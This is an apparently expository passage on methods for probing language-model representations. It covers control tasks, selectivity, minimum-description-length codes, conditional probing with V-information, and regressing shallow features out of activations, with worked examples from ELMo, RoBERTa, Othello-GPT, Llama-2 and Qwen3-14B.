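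Layer 2's selectivity is 10.8 points higher than the untrained network's, and 10.5 of those points come from lower accuracy on the control task. So the result shows mainly that words are harder to identify from layer 2. It is plausible to infer from this that the layer has learned grammar, and the inference fits Zhang and Bowman's finding that trained networks retain less information about nearby words than untrained ones. But layer 2 could get the same scores if it kept a coarse grouping of words already present in the trained embeddings and lost the finer detail. Selectivity can't rule this out, because it doesn't compare a layer with its input.

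### High selectivity despite input leakage

Control tasks test for memorisation and do not detect input leakage. According to Barez and colleagues, high selectivity indicates that the probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is a fair reading if "encodes" means only that the property is decodable. High selectivity does not show that the network computed the property, since layer 0 can also encode it.

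Trained embeddings group words by meaning. A real label such as "positive adjective" follows this grouping and random labels do not, so the real task is easier for the probe to learn and selectivity is high before any layer has run.

Leung's plain-sentiment probe on Gemma 3 1B was already perfect on the embeddings (layer 0). Leung also trained a probe on shuffled labels at each layer and reports that selectivity peaked at 0.73, at layer 3. The probe at layer 3 did nothing that it could not do at layer 0, so this peak is not strong evidence about what the model computes, although it would look like it without the layer 0 result. Leung also interprets the result as a real signal that was present in the input.

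The selectivity of 0.73 is also too high. With an accuracy of 1.00, it implies a control accuracy of about 0.27, but a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.50 on two equally common classes. The expected selectivity of a perfect probe is therefore 0.50.

A score of 0.27 on 48 test prompts means about 13 correct answers, where chance would give 24. If the prompts were independent, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{48 \times 0.25} \approx 3.5$ prompts, and 13 would be about three standard deviations too low. But prompts that share an adjective are not independent, and if the 48 prompts were equivalent to twelve independent ones, 0.27 would be only 1.6 standard deviations below 0.50. It is also the most extreme score among 27 layers. The difference from 0.50 is therefore probably noise from a small test set and a single shuffle.

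Averaging over repeated shuffles removes most of this noise. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles on each of three trained copies of its models, and the average control accuracy on a balanced two-way label stayed between 0.498 and 0.502.

Selectivity in newer models should be interpreted with the same caution. Li and Subramani probed 25 models in six languages for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages and close to zero for lemmas. They conclude that the models learn general rules for inflection and memorise lemmas.

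Linear probes for inflection, however, scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly every layer, including the earliest, in most of the languages. English past-tense verbs usually end in "-ed", and trained embeddings carry information about spelling, so the probes may have needed little beyond the embeddings. The low selectivity for lemmas may be due more to the task than to the models. A word's lemma hardly ever depends on context, so predicting it is a lookup from words to labels, much like the control task.

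### Which labels to shuffle

Researchers use "control labels" for several procedures that test different things.

| Labels randomised | What lets the control probe beat chance on test data | What the control can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each example | Nothing, unless there is a fault such as duplicates across the split | Faults in the procedure |
| Once for each word type | Recognising words from the training data | Memorised words |
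| Within groups that share a feature | The feature's real connection with the label | How much of the score the feature could explain |

Shuffling labels per example is the most common version of this control and the least informative. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the inputs, so a probe of any capacity should score at chance on test data. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to predict a three-way label describing the evidence available to the model. The probes scored from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, where chance is one third.

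When control labels are shuffled by example, selectivity is just accuracy minus chance, plus noise. Leung shuffled his control labels this way, so his selectivity could not add information beyond his accuracy. Hewitt and Liang distinguish this shuffling, which leaves no structure in the labels, from their own random labels, which have a strong structure because each word always gets the same label.

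*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the simple shuffle more carefully. It permutes the training labels but not the test labels, and treats the result only as a check that labels and representations are associated. It also trains a separate classifier on short runs of characters from the text to test whether the wording predicts the label.

Control labels need to be assigned to whatever the probe could memorise, which may be a sequence of tokens rather than a single word type. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed Pythia models for statistics such as the probability of a token given the previous one. The real value of that statistic depends on a pair of tokens, so they assigned a random value to each pair. For statistics over three tokens, they assigned one to each triple.

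If no word occurs in both the training and the test data, the share $q$ in the formula for the best control accuracy is zero, and the control can only score at chance. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, skip control tasks for this reason. Their probes predict how often a letter occurs in a word, and their split keeps every test word out of training. This prevents the probe from looking up memorised words, but it can still use information in the embeddings. MW and JB's linear probes could read a token's first letter from layer 0, and Leung's sentiment probe worked on adjectives that weren't in its training data.

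### A control matched to a suspected shortcut

Shuffling within groups is more useful when a researcher suspects that a probe relies on a particular shallow feature. She groups the examples by that feature and shuffles the real labels inside each group. The feature then predicts the label exactly as well as before, but within a group nothing else about the example is related to the label. A new probe trained on the shuffled labels shows how accurate a probe could be using that feature alone.

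Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) provide a good example to follow in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They studied chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. For each token in a chain, they copied the model's activation vector into a separate run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if that run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. They then used a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

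Over 25 reasoning tasks, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.836 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 on Qwen 2.5 7B. But vectors from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating how far into the chain a vector came from. To test for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two sets of control probes.

| Control labels | Control AUROC, LLaMA | Selectivity, LLaMA | Control AUROC, Qwen | Selectivity, Qwen |
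|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The control that assigns one random label to each position adapts Hewitt and Liang's design, using positions instead of words. Its score shows that the vectors contain some information about position. The within-position shuffle better tests whether position explains the original scores, because it keeps each position's true success rate. A probe that used only those rates would score about 0.55 or 0.53, barely above guessing, so position explains little of the original scores. The random-label control scores higher because position completely determines its labels but is only weakly related to the real ones.

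Selectivity within positions was above zero for all 50 probes. It was only 0.042 for the Qwen probe on questions about causes, but that probe's AUROC was itself just 0.524.

This control rules out only position as an explanation. Some questions, for instance, are easier than others, and their vectors may recover the answer more often at every position. Shuffling labels across questions breaks the link between a question's difficulty and its labels, so a probe that detects easy questions from their topic would still show positive selectivity. Testing for this would require another control, grouped by topic or difficulty, or a text-only baseline.

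*Refit the Probe* applies the same idea to networks that track a changing state through a sequence, such as the nesting of brackets. It swaps whole lists of labels between sequences, so each position keeps its usual mix of labels. On the bracket task, predicting the label from position alone gives 24.2% accuracy. The control probes scored within 0.1 points of that, and the real probes reached 100%.

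Shuffling labels within groups of prompts that share an adjective would also have exposed the leak in Leung's plain-sentiment data. Every prompt with "wonderful" has the same label, so shuffling within the group changes nothing, the control probe is as accurate as the real one, and selectivity is zero. In the negated version, each adjective occurs equally often with both labels. Shuffling within groups then makes the labels random, the control probe's accuracy falls to about 50%, and selectivity at layer 8 is about 0.5. The method works here because the researcher named the right feature in advance, which isn't necessary when comparing a layer with its own input.

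### Control accuracy depends on the representation too

Researchers often use Hewitt and Liang's control task to measure a probe's capacity. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that it also measures the representation. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and, instead of attaching a classifier, trained a prefix of up to 200 vectors to place before the input, so that the model itself would produce the label as its next token. They compared this method with ordinary probes on part-of-speech tagging, using both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

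| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control tags, trained | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control tags, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy falls from one network to the other for all three methods, so it depends on more than the method's capacity to memorise. For prompting, it drops from 74.5% to about the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

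The two controls also give opposite results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe, which would make it the worst method. But it would be the best method by the random-network control, because it learns almost nothing about the real tags from that network.

The objection is right about what the score measures, and Hewitt and Liang's account implies it, because a probe must identify a word before it can produce the memorized label. Their comparison of ELMo's layers depends on this. Random weights don't always make words harder to identify. Their untrained LSTM made the control task easier, perhaps because it kept ELMo's trained embeddings, while the random GPT-2 had no trained embeddings.

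Selectivity is therefore safest for choosing between probes on one representation. When it differs between layers or networks, the researcher should report accuracy on both the real task and the control task, because a change in how easily the probe can identify the words can produce the whole difference. Selectivity is harder to interpret with prompting, because the trained prefix changes how GPT-2 processes the input, so GPT-2's own layers may help to memorise the random labels.

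### Counting bits instead of correct answers

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much effort it took to reach that accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.15 bits at $p = 0.9$.

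Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total has to include the cost of getting one to him. The online code handles this by training in stages. Alice sends the labels of a small first block, 0.1% of the data, without using any probe. Both train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the dataset is complete. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the length is

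$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $x$ are the representations, $y$ the labels and $\theta_i$ the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that learns the labels from few examples gets a short code. One that has to see each word before it can label it pays heavily in the early blocks, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

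The variational code instead charges for describing the weights:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\big[D(w)\big]$$

Here $D(w)$ is the number of bits needed to send all the labels using a probe with weights $w$, $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution learned in training. The $\mathrm{KL}$ term is the number of bits needed to describe $\beta$ given $\alpha$, and it grows when the probe needs more weights or more precise ones. The online code is easier to run because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

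Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Variational code, real / control (kilobits) | Online code, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

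At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This is possible because a layer-0 vector identifies the word exactly, which is enough to determine its random tag, but can't show whether, say, "bank" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Selectivity is therefore negative, but the random tags need a much longer code. The variational method also prunes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 0 it kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random tags.

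At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real tags in eight of ten combinations of probe size and depth, but the real tags always had the shorter code. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by codelength stayed the same. Hewitt and Liang had earlier got clearer results by shrinking the probe, and Zhang and Bowman by shrinking its training set. Voita and Titov point out that the two codes account for both probe size and training set size without a search for the right setting.

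A short code is not evidence that the network computed the label. Leung's plain-sentiment labels should have a short code at layer 0, because a single direction in the embeddings accounts for them. Codelength has to be compared across networks and layers, just as accuracy does. In a larger part-of-speech experiment, Voita and Titov needed 483 kilobits to encode the labels with ELMo's embeddings alone and 209 with its first trained layer. When they kept the embeddings and randomised everything above them, the code took 273 kilobits, so random mixing of the words produced about three quarters of the saving.

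## Measuring what a layer adds to its input

Most of the comparisons so far subtract a baseline score from the layer's score, where the baseline is layer 0, the text or an untrained network. This works as long as the layer still holds the information in the baseline. If the layer has lost some of that information, the difference combines the loss with the gain, and it can be negative even when the layer has computed something new.

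### How subtraction can mislead

Suppose the label is whether a word is a noun or a verb, and the two tags are equally common. In 90 of every 100 tokens, the word itself determines the tag, as with "kitchen" or "arrive". The other 10 are ambiguous words like "run", which are nouns half the time and verbs half the time. Now suppose a layer encodes the tags of those 10 tokens and nothing about the other 90.

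| The probe reads | Accuracy | Uncertainty removed (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| The word | 90 + 5 = 95% | 0.9 |
| The layer | 10 + 45 = 55% | 0.1 |
| Both | 100% | 1.0 |

Adding the layer to the word raises accuracy by 5 points and removes another 0.1 bits of uncertainty. No layer could have added more, because that was all the uncertainty that remained given the word. Subtracting the word's score from the layer's gives −40 points, or −0.8 bits, so a researcher who looked only at that difference would wrongly call the layer nearly worthless.

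The gain looks different in accuracy than in bits because accuracy gives credit for lucky guesses. A probe that sees only the word gets five of the ten ambiguous tokens right by chance, which leaves only five points to gain. An even guess gets no credit when the gain is measured in bits, so chance doesn't reduce the room for improvement in the same way.

A linear probe can combine the two sources. Let $b$ be $+1$ for words that are always nouns, $-1$ for words that are always verbs and 0 for ambiguous ones. Let $r$ be the layer's signal, which is $+1$ on ambiguous tokens used as nouns, $-1$ on ambiguous tokens used as verbs and 0 elsewhere. The sum $b + r$ has the right sign for every token.

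Real layers also lose information about their input, though less selectively. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that a word becomes steadily harder to identify from its own vector through most of BERT, so subtracting the input-layer baseline will tend to undervalue the deeper layers.

### Conditional probing

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed giving the baseline to both probes, so that the layer only needs to contribute information the baseline lacks.

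1. Choose a baseline representation $B$, such as the word's layer-0 vector.
2. Train a probe on $B$ joined end to end with the layer's representation $R$.
3. Train the same kind of probe on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros as long as $R$.
4. Score both on held-out examples and take the difference:

$$\mathrm{score}([B;R]) - \mathrm{score}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same width. Any constant would do, and so would training the second probe on $B$ alone.

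Padding $B$ with zeros to match the width of $[B;R]$ does not give the two probes equal room to overfit, because weights that multiply zeros have no effect. With few training examples, the probe on $[B;R]$ may do worse than the probe on $B$ just because it has more coordinates to fit. A researcher can estimate this effect by joining $B$ to the layer's vector for another, randomly chosen example. Any drop below the baseline's score then comes from the extra coordinates.

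The method leaves the activations as they are, unlike regressing the shallow feature out of them, which changes what the probe reads.

### The same quantity in bits

If the score is cross-entropy, the difference estimates a version of V-information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of probes, for example all linear ones. The V-entropy of the label is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach:

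$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label after receiving $R$. Without any input, the best a probe can do is to give every example the same probabilities, and its loss is then $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$. V-information is the reduction from there, and conditional V-information is the reduction when the probe already has the baseline:

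$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y)$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R) = I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B)$$

The definition requires that a probe in the family be able to ignore any of its inputs, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. A linear probe can do this by setting weights to zero, but a probe whose first layer is frozen at random weights cannot, because that layer mixes $B$ and $R$ before they reach any trainable weights. When the condition holds, an extra input can't increase the V-entropy, so the conditional gain is never negative.

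It is also never smaller than the result of subtraction. The gap between the two is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B) - \big[I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) - I_{\mathcal V}(B \to Y)\big] = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R) \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the usable information that the layer has lost, which is what the baseline would still add for a probe that already receives the layer. In the noun and verb example, it is 0.9 bits, the difference between −0.8 and +0.1.

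Garg (2026) shows in *How High Is 0.6?* that when the label is a number, such as a city's latitude, conditional V-information is the label's variance times the increase in $R^2$ from adding the layer to the baseline.

### Part of speech in the deeper layers

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo with linear probes, using layer 0 as the baseline. The values are in bits.

| Label | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
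|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation to the parent word | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment of the sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's layer 2 does worse on part of speech partly because words are harder to identify from it. The conditional figures support this, since giving the probe the word halves layer 2's deficit on the coarse tags. But the deficit is small, and the estimates have errors of at least 0.01. Estimation error is visible for sentiment at layer 1, where the conditional gain is smaller than the subtracted gain. The inequality above shows that this could not happen with exact values.

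The evidence is clearer for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with twelve layers above its embeddings. The gains below are calculated from the V-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues published for the 17 tags.

| RoBERTa layer | Subtraction (bits) | Conditional (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

The part-of-speech gain falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtraction, but by only 3% when measured by conditioning. So the deep layers keep nearly all of the part-of-speech information that layer 0 lacks, and most of the apparent decline comes from losing information that layer 0 already had. For grammatical relations, conditioning reduces the drop between the same two layers from 0.12 to 0.09 bits. It hardly changes the results for names or sentiment. The gain on sentiment peaks at layer 7 with either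 method and has dropped by more than half at layer 12.

For the word-level labels, $B$ is only the word's own embedding, so these gains include whatever attention copies from neighbouring words, unless the researcher also puts the neighbours' embeddings into $B$. This is less of a problem for the sentiment result, because Hewitt and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words at every layer, and the baseline therefore already included every word in the sentence. That baseline left 0.64 bits of uncertainty, and adding layer 7 reduced it by 0.19 bits.

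### The dispute over mutual information

A year earlier, Pimentel and colleagues had proposed using probes to estimate a different quantity, mutual information, which puts no limit on the classifier. Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so the best probe is the most accurate one.

To put the number in context, they compare the representation with a control function, $c(R)$, which throws some of it away. Theirs recovers the word from its BERT vector and looks up a fixed vector for that word. They call the difference the gain:

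$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)) = I(Y; R \mid c(R))$$

The second equality holds because $c(R)$ is computed from $R$, so $R$ contains all the information in $c(R)$. Subtracting and conditioning therefore give the same answer, and the gain can't be negative.

Real probes gave negative gains anyway. On part of speech, BERT beat the fastText vectors in only five of eleven languages.

| Language | Gain over fastText (bits) | Gain over one-hot vectors (bits) |
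|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Czech | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tamil | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 |

Both sets of fixed vectors identify the word, so perfect probes would give equal gains in the two columns. The columns differ because fastText builds its vectors partly from pieces of words, so a probe can use the ending of a word that was not in its training data. A one-hot vector for such a word is useless to the probe. The differences between the columns measure how easily a probe can extract the tag, which mutual information does not measure.

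Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to imperfect probes and call for a precise definition of "ease of extraction". Hewitt and colleagues give a more specific explanation. The estimated gain is one probe's result on $R$ minus another's on $c(R)$, so it falls when BERT makes the word harder for a probe to read. Joining the fastText vectors to BERT's would test this. If the Turkish gain then became positive, that would mean BERT had been adding information from context.

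The two sides disagree most sharply about the whole input. A network computes $R$ from the sentence $X$, so once the sentence is known, $R$ has nothing left to tell:

$$I(Y;R \mid X) = 0$$

This is true of every layer of every network, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that looking for syntax in a sentence's vectors makes little sense under their definition. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. They point out that a table assigning every sentence its own arbitrary number would have as much mutual information with any label as BERT does, but would not be useful.

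The second conclusion fits the purpose of probing better, but both quantities are useful. With perfect probes, the gain over a word's identity is $I(Y;X \mid W)$, where $W$ is the word. It measures how much the rest of the sentence reveals about the word's tag beyond what the word itself reveals, which is a property of a language such as English or Turkish. Conditional V-information measures how much easier a layer makes it for one family of probes to predict the label. It can distinguish between layers and between networks, but the researcher has to justify the choice of family because another family may give a different result.

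In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argued that Hewitt and Liang's selectivity and the gain over a control function, when measured in cross-entropy, differ only by irrelevant terms. Belinkov describes the two criteria as almost equivalent in theory and in practice. The evidence for this is weak. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French (1 would mean identical rankings). Zhu and Rudzicz call these correlations high because switching from accuracy to cross-entropy within one criterion gave correlations just as low.

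Their derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels are fixed for each word, and their probes predict them from ELMo with up to 93% accuracy. High selectivity is not a substitute for measuring the gain over the input.

### When the baseline leaves nothing to gain

No layer can remove more uncertainty than the baseline leaves:

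$$0 \le I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B) \le H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B)$$

If a probe on $B$ already predicts the label perfectly, the conditional gain is zero at every layer, whatever the layers compute. In Leung's plain-sentiment data, the layer 0 probe scored 100%, so conditional probing can't show what later layers add. A small gain in bits may still appear, because a probe that always picks the right label but gives it only 90% probability has a remaining loss of 0.15 bits, which adding more coordinates can reduce. When the labels are that easy to separate, such a gain probably comes from the penalty on large weights or from stopping training early.

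Garg proposes reporting the gain as a share of the room available. The floor $\rho_B^2$ is the best $R^2$ that the baseline allows, the ceiling $\rho_X^2$ is the best that the full input allows, and the distance between them is the headroom. The share is

$$U = \frac{R^2_{B,R} - \rho_B^2}{\rho_X^2 - \rho_B^2}$$

where $R^2_{B,R}$ is the score of a probe on the baseline and the representation together. Garg's usual version scores a probe on the representation alone, and so inherits the weakness of subtraction.

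The normalisation helps most when the data changes. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an effect from the results of several studies. To weight the studies properly, the network has to infer how much the true effect varies between them, which isn't given in the input. On test data dominated by sampling noise, the conditional gain for the studies' total weight fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because noisier results reveal less about the variation. The network recovered about 95% of the headroom both times, so the smaller gain didn't mean that the representation had become half as good.

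When there is very little headroom above the floor, the share of it that a probe gains becomes erratic. Garg re-examined probes from 2024 that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, and classifiers based on word and character counts were right 92% to 98% of the time. For education, the probe scored 0.96 against a floor of 0.97, or −24% of the headroom. For gender, it scored 0.94 against a floor of 0.92, or +27%. Both probe scores lie within the floor's margin of error, so these percentages mean very little. The conversations were generated by language models playing users with a given attribute, and Garg notes that one cannot tell from such data whether the model represents its user.

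A different test set can give a probe room to beat the text baseline. Text classifiers scored 97% to 99% on two sets of true and false statements about which number is larger or smaller. When Garg trained one on these and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, it fell to 49%, while published probes on Llama-2 reached 97% on the same transfer. This is good evidence that the probes use something beyond the wording, although word counts are unlikely to transfer well between sets that share so few words. A harder transfer went from "larger than" to "smaller than", where the same wording has the opposite label. The text classifier got every statement wrong and the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model got 93% wrong, so the probe was apparently following the wording too.

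For some tasks, theory shows in advance that a probe cannot beat the baseline. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models long sequences from 40 artificial processes with hidden states. It tested whether the activations represent the belief state, meaning the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. Because a model could instead track only the probabilities of the next symbol, the study measured how much better linear probes recovered the belief state than they could from those probabilities alone. Across the processes, this surplus followed the theoretical prediction. For one process, called Mess3, both the predicted and observed surpluses were zero, because each set of probabilities is a linear function of the other and no linear probe can tell the two hypotheses apart.

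### Conditional probing on a game-playing model

Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on sequences of Othello moves, offers a cleaner test because the moves determine the board exactly, so the highest possible accuracy is 100%. Each move places a disc and usually flips some of the opponent's. Garg used a baseline that records which player placed each disc and when, but does not compute the flips. Linear probes predicted the state of each square, with the colours described in two ways.

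| Label for each square | Baseline | Layer | Both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 76.8% | 74.5% | 76.7% | −0.1 points |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 80.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 18 points |

"Mine" is the colour of the player about to move. The layer adds nearly everything that the flips contribute when the board is labelled this way, but nothing when the same board is labelled black and white.

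The difference comes from the type of probe. Whether a disc is black is an exclusive or of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot compute from those two features. A nonlinear probe on the layer reached 89% on black and white, compared with 80% for the best classifier on the baseline. So the −0.1 applies only to linear probes and does not show that Othello-GPT lacks the information.

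The result also depends on the baseline. The nonlinear probe recovers 72% of the headroom on black and white when the baseline uses only the square's position and the move number, but 45% when the baseline uses the full record of placements. Garg recommends reporting a series of baselines, each containing the one before, so that readers can see which piece of information accounts for the score.

Garg's analysis of place names would be a good candidate for conditional probing. Published probes on Llama-2 predicted the coordinates of places in New York City with an $R^2$ of 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest. A classifier using short runs of letters in the names reached 0.33, helped by borough names and street numbers. Subtracting this baseline from the smallest model's score gives −0.11, but the model's activations could still contain useful information that the letters lack.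 Testing this would require a probe that takes both the activations and the letters as input.

An earlier layer can also serve as the baseline. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines the usable information that one representation has about a label beyond what another provides. The same calculation could show whether layer 20 provides any usable information about the label that layer 10 does not.

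### Subtracting what an untrained network adds

Random layers can produce a positive conditional gain too. To find out how much of the gain training accounts for, the researcher computes the same quantity for the untrained control and subtracts it:

$$D = I_{\mathcal V}(R_{\text{trained}} \to Y \mid B) - I_{\mathcal V}(R_{\text{random}} \to Y \mid B_{\text{random}})$$

Here $B_{\text{random}}$ is layer 0 of the untrained copy. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

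| Network | Uncertainty left by layer 0 (bits) | Left by layers 0 and 8 together | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Everything random | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The trained layers add 0.30 bits to the embeddings and random layers add 0.15, so training the layers accounts for half of the gain. Comparing the trained network directly with the fully random one would give a difference of 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 bits, but 0.20 bits of that come from the embeddings.

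Keeping the trained embeddings makes the comparison cleaner. Both networks then start with the same headroom, whereas a fully random one has more left to gain. The baseline term also cancels, leaving

$$D = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R_{\text{random}}) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R_{\text{trained}})$$

This is the ordinary untrained control, except that both probes also receive the embeddings. This addresses the objection that random layers are too easy to beat because they damage their input. With the embeddings available to both probes, a trained network can no longer beat a random one merely by passing the words through intact.

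The double difference $D$ combines the errors of four V-entropies. If those errors are independent and 0.01 bits each, $D$ has an error of 0.02 bits. Scoring every probe on the same test examples usually reduces this error, and averaging over several random copies makes $D$ depend less on any one copy.

Voita and Titov's comparison of trained and random layers on ELMo's embeddings comes close to this calculation with real data. But they encoded the labels from each layer without joining the embeddings to it, so the trained layer's 64-kilobit advantage also includes any difference in how well the two networks preserved the words.

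## Removing the shallow feature from the data

Conditional probing leaves the shallow feature in place and measures what a layer adds to it. When the feature predicts the label perfectly, the layer has nothing left to add, so the method is uninformative. A researcher can then try to remove the feature, either statistically, by subtracting from the activations whatever the feature predicts about them, or by changing the examples so that the feature no longer goes with the label. The statistical approach takes much less work because it needs no new data, but it fails when the feature predicts the label best.

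### Regressing the feature out of the activations

Let $f_i$ list the shallow features of example $i$, such as its length and its number of answer options. The researcher fits a linear regression that predicts the activations from these features, then keeps what the regression could not predict:

$$r_i = h_i - (A f_i + c)$$

Here $A$ and $c$ are the fitted coefficients. The researcher then trains a new probe on the residuals $r_i$. If the probe still does well, its performance can't be due to a linear effect of those features.

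The regression should be fitted only on the training examples. *Family lexicon*, a study that used language models to predict brain activity related to people and places, controlled for the length of names this way, fitting the regression on each training set and using the residuals for both training and test data. If a researcher fits the regression on all the examples, the residuals of each group average zero over the whole dataset. A group whose training residuals average above zero must then have test residuals that average below zero, or the reverse, which can make a probe perform below chance.

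How much of the label survives depends on how closely the feature follows it. Take a single coordinate that responds to both the label $y$ and a shallow feature $s$, each scaled to variance 1, with correlation $\rho$ between them:

$$h = \beta y + \gamma s + \varepsilon$$

If the noise $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to either, regressing out $s$ leaves

$$r = \beta\,(y - \rho s) + \varepsilon$$

Removing the shallow feature eliminates the term $\gamma s$, as intended, but it also reduces the variance of the label's part from $\beta^2$ to $\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$. Three quarters of that variance remains at a correlation of 0.5, but only 19% remains at 0.9. At a correlation of 1, none remains, however strongly the coordinate responded to the label.

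### Reasoning modes in Qwen3-14B

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used this kind of regression to question the common claim that language models have separate internal representations for different kinds of reasoning. They took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks and labelled each task by the benchmark it came from. LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic puzzles, stood for deduction. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, stood for induction. αNLI, where the task is to choose which hypothesis better explains two observations, stood for abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation.

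They ran the tasks through Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer open model, and probed the last token of the prompt at every layer. Probe accuracy rose from near chance in the first layers to 100% at layer 32. The three classes also formed well-separated clusters, with an estimated 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6 dimensions. The low starting accuracy means little because every prompt ended with the same line.

Sahoo and colleagues designed the experiment to show how misleading a perfect probe score can be. A probe for the source dataset also scored 100%, necessarily, because source and label sort the tasks into the same three groups. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, so the number of options did not fully explain the result. They then regressed the source, the number of options and the length of the model's response out of the layer-32 activations. A probe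 on the residuals scored about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

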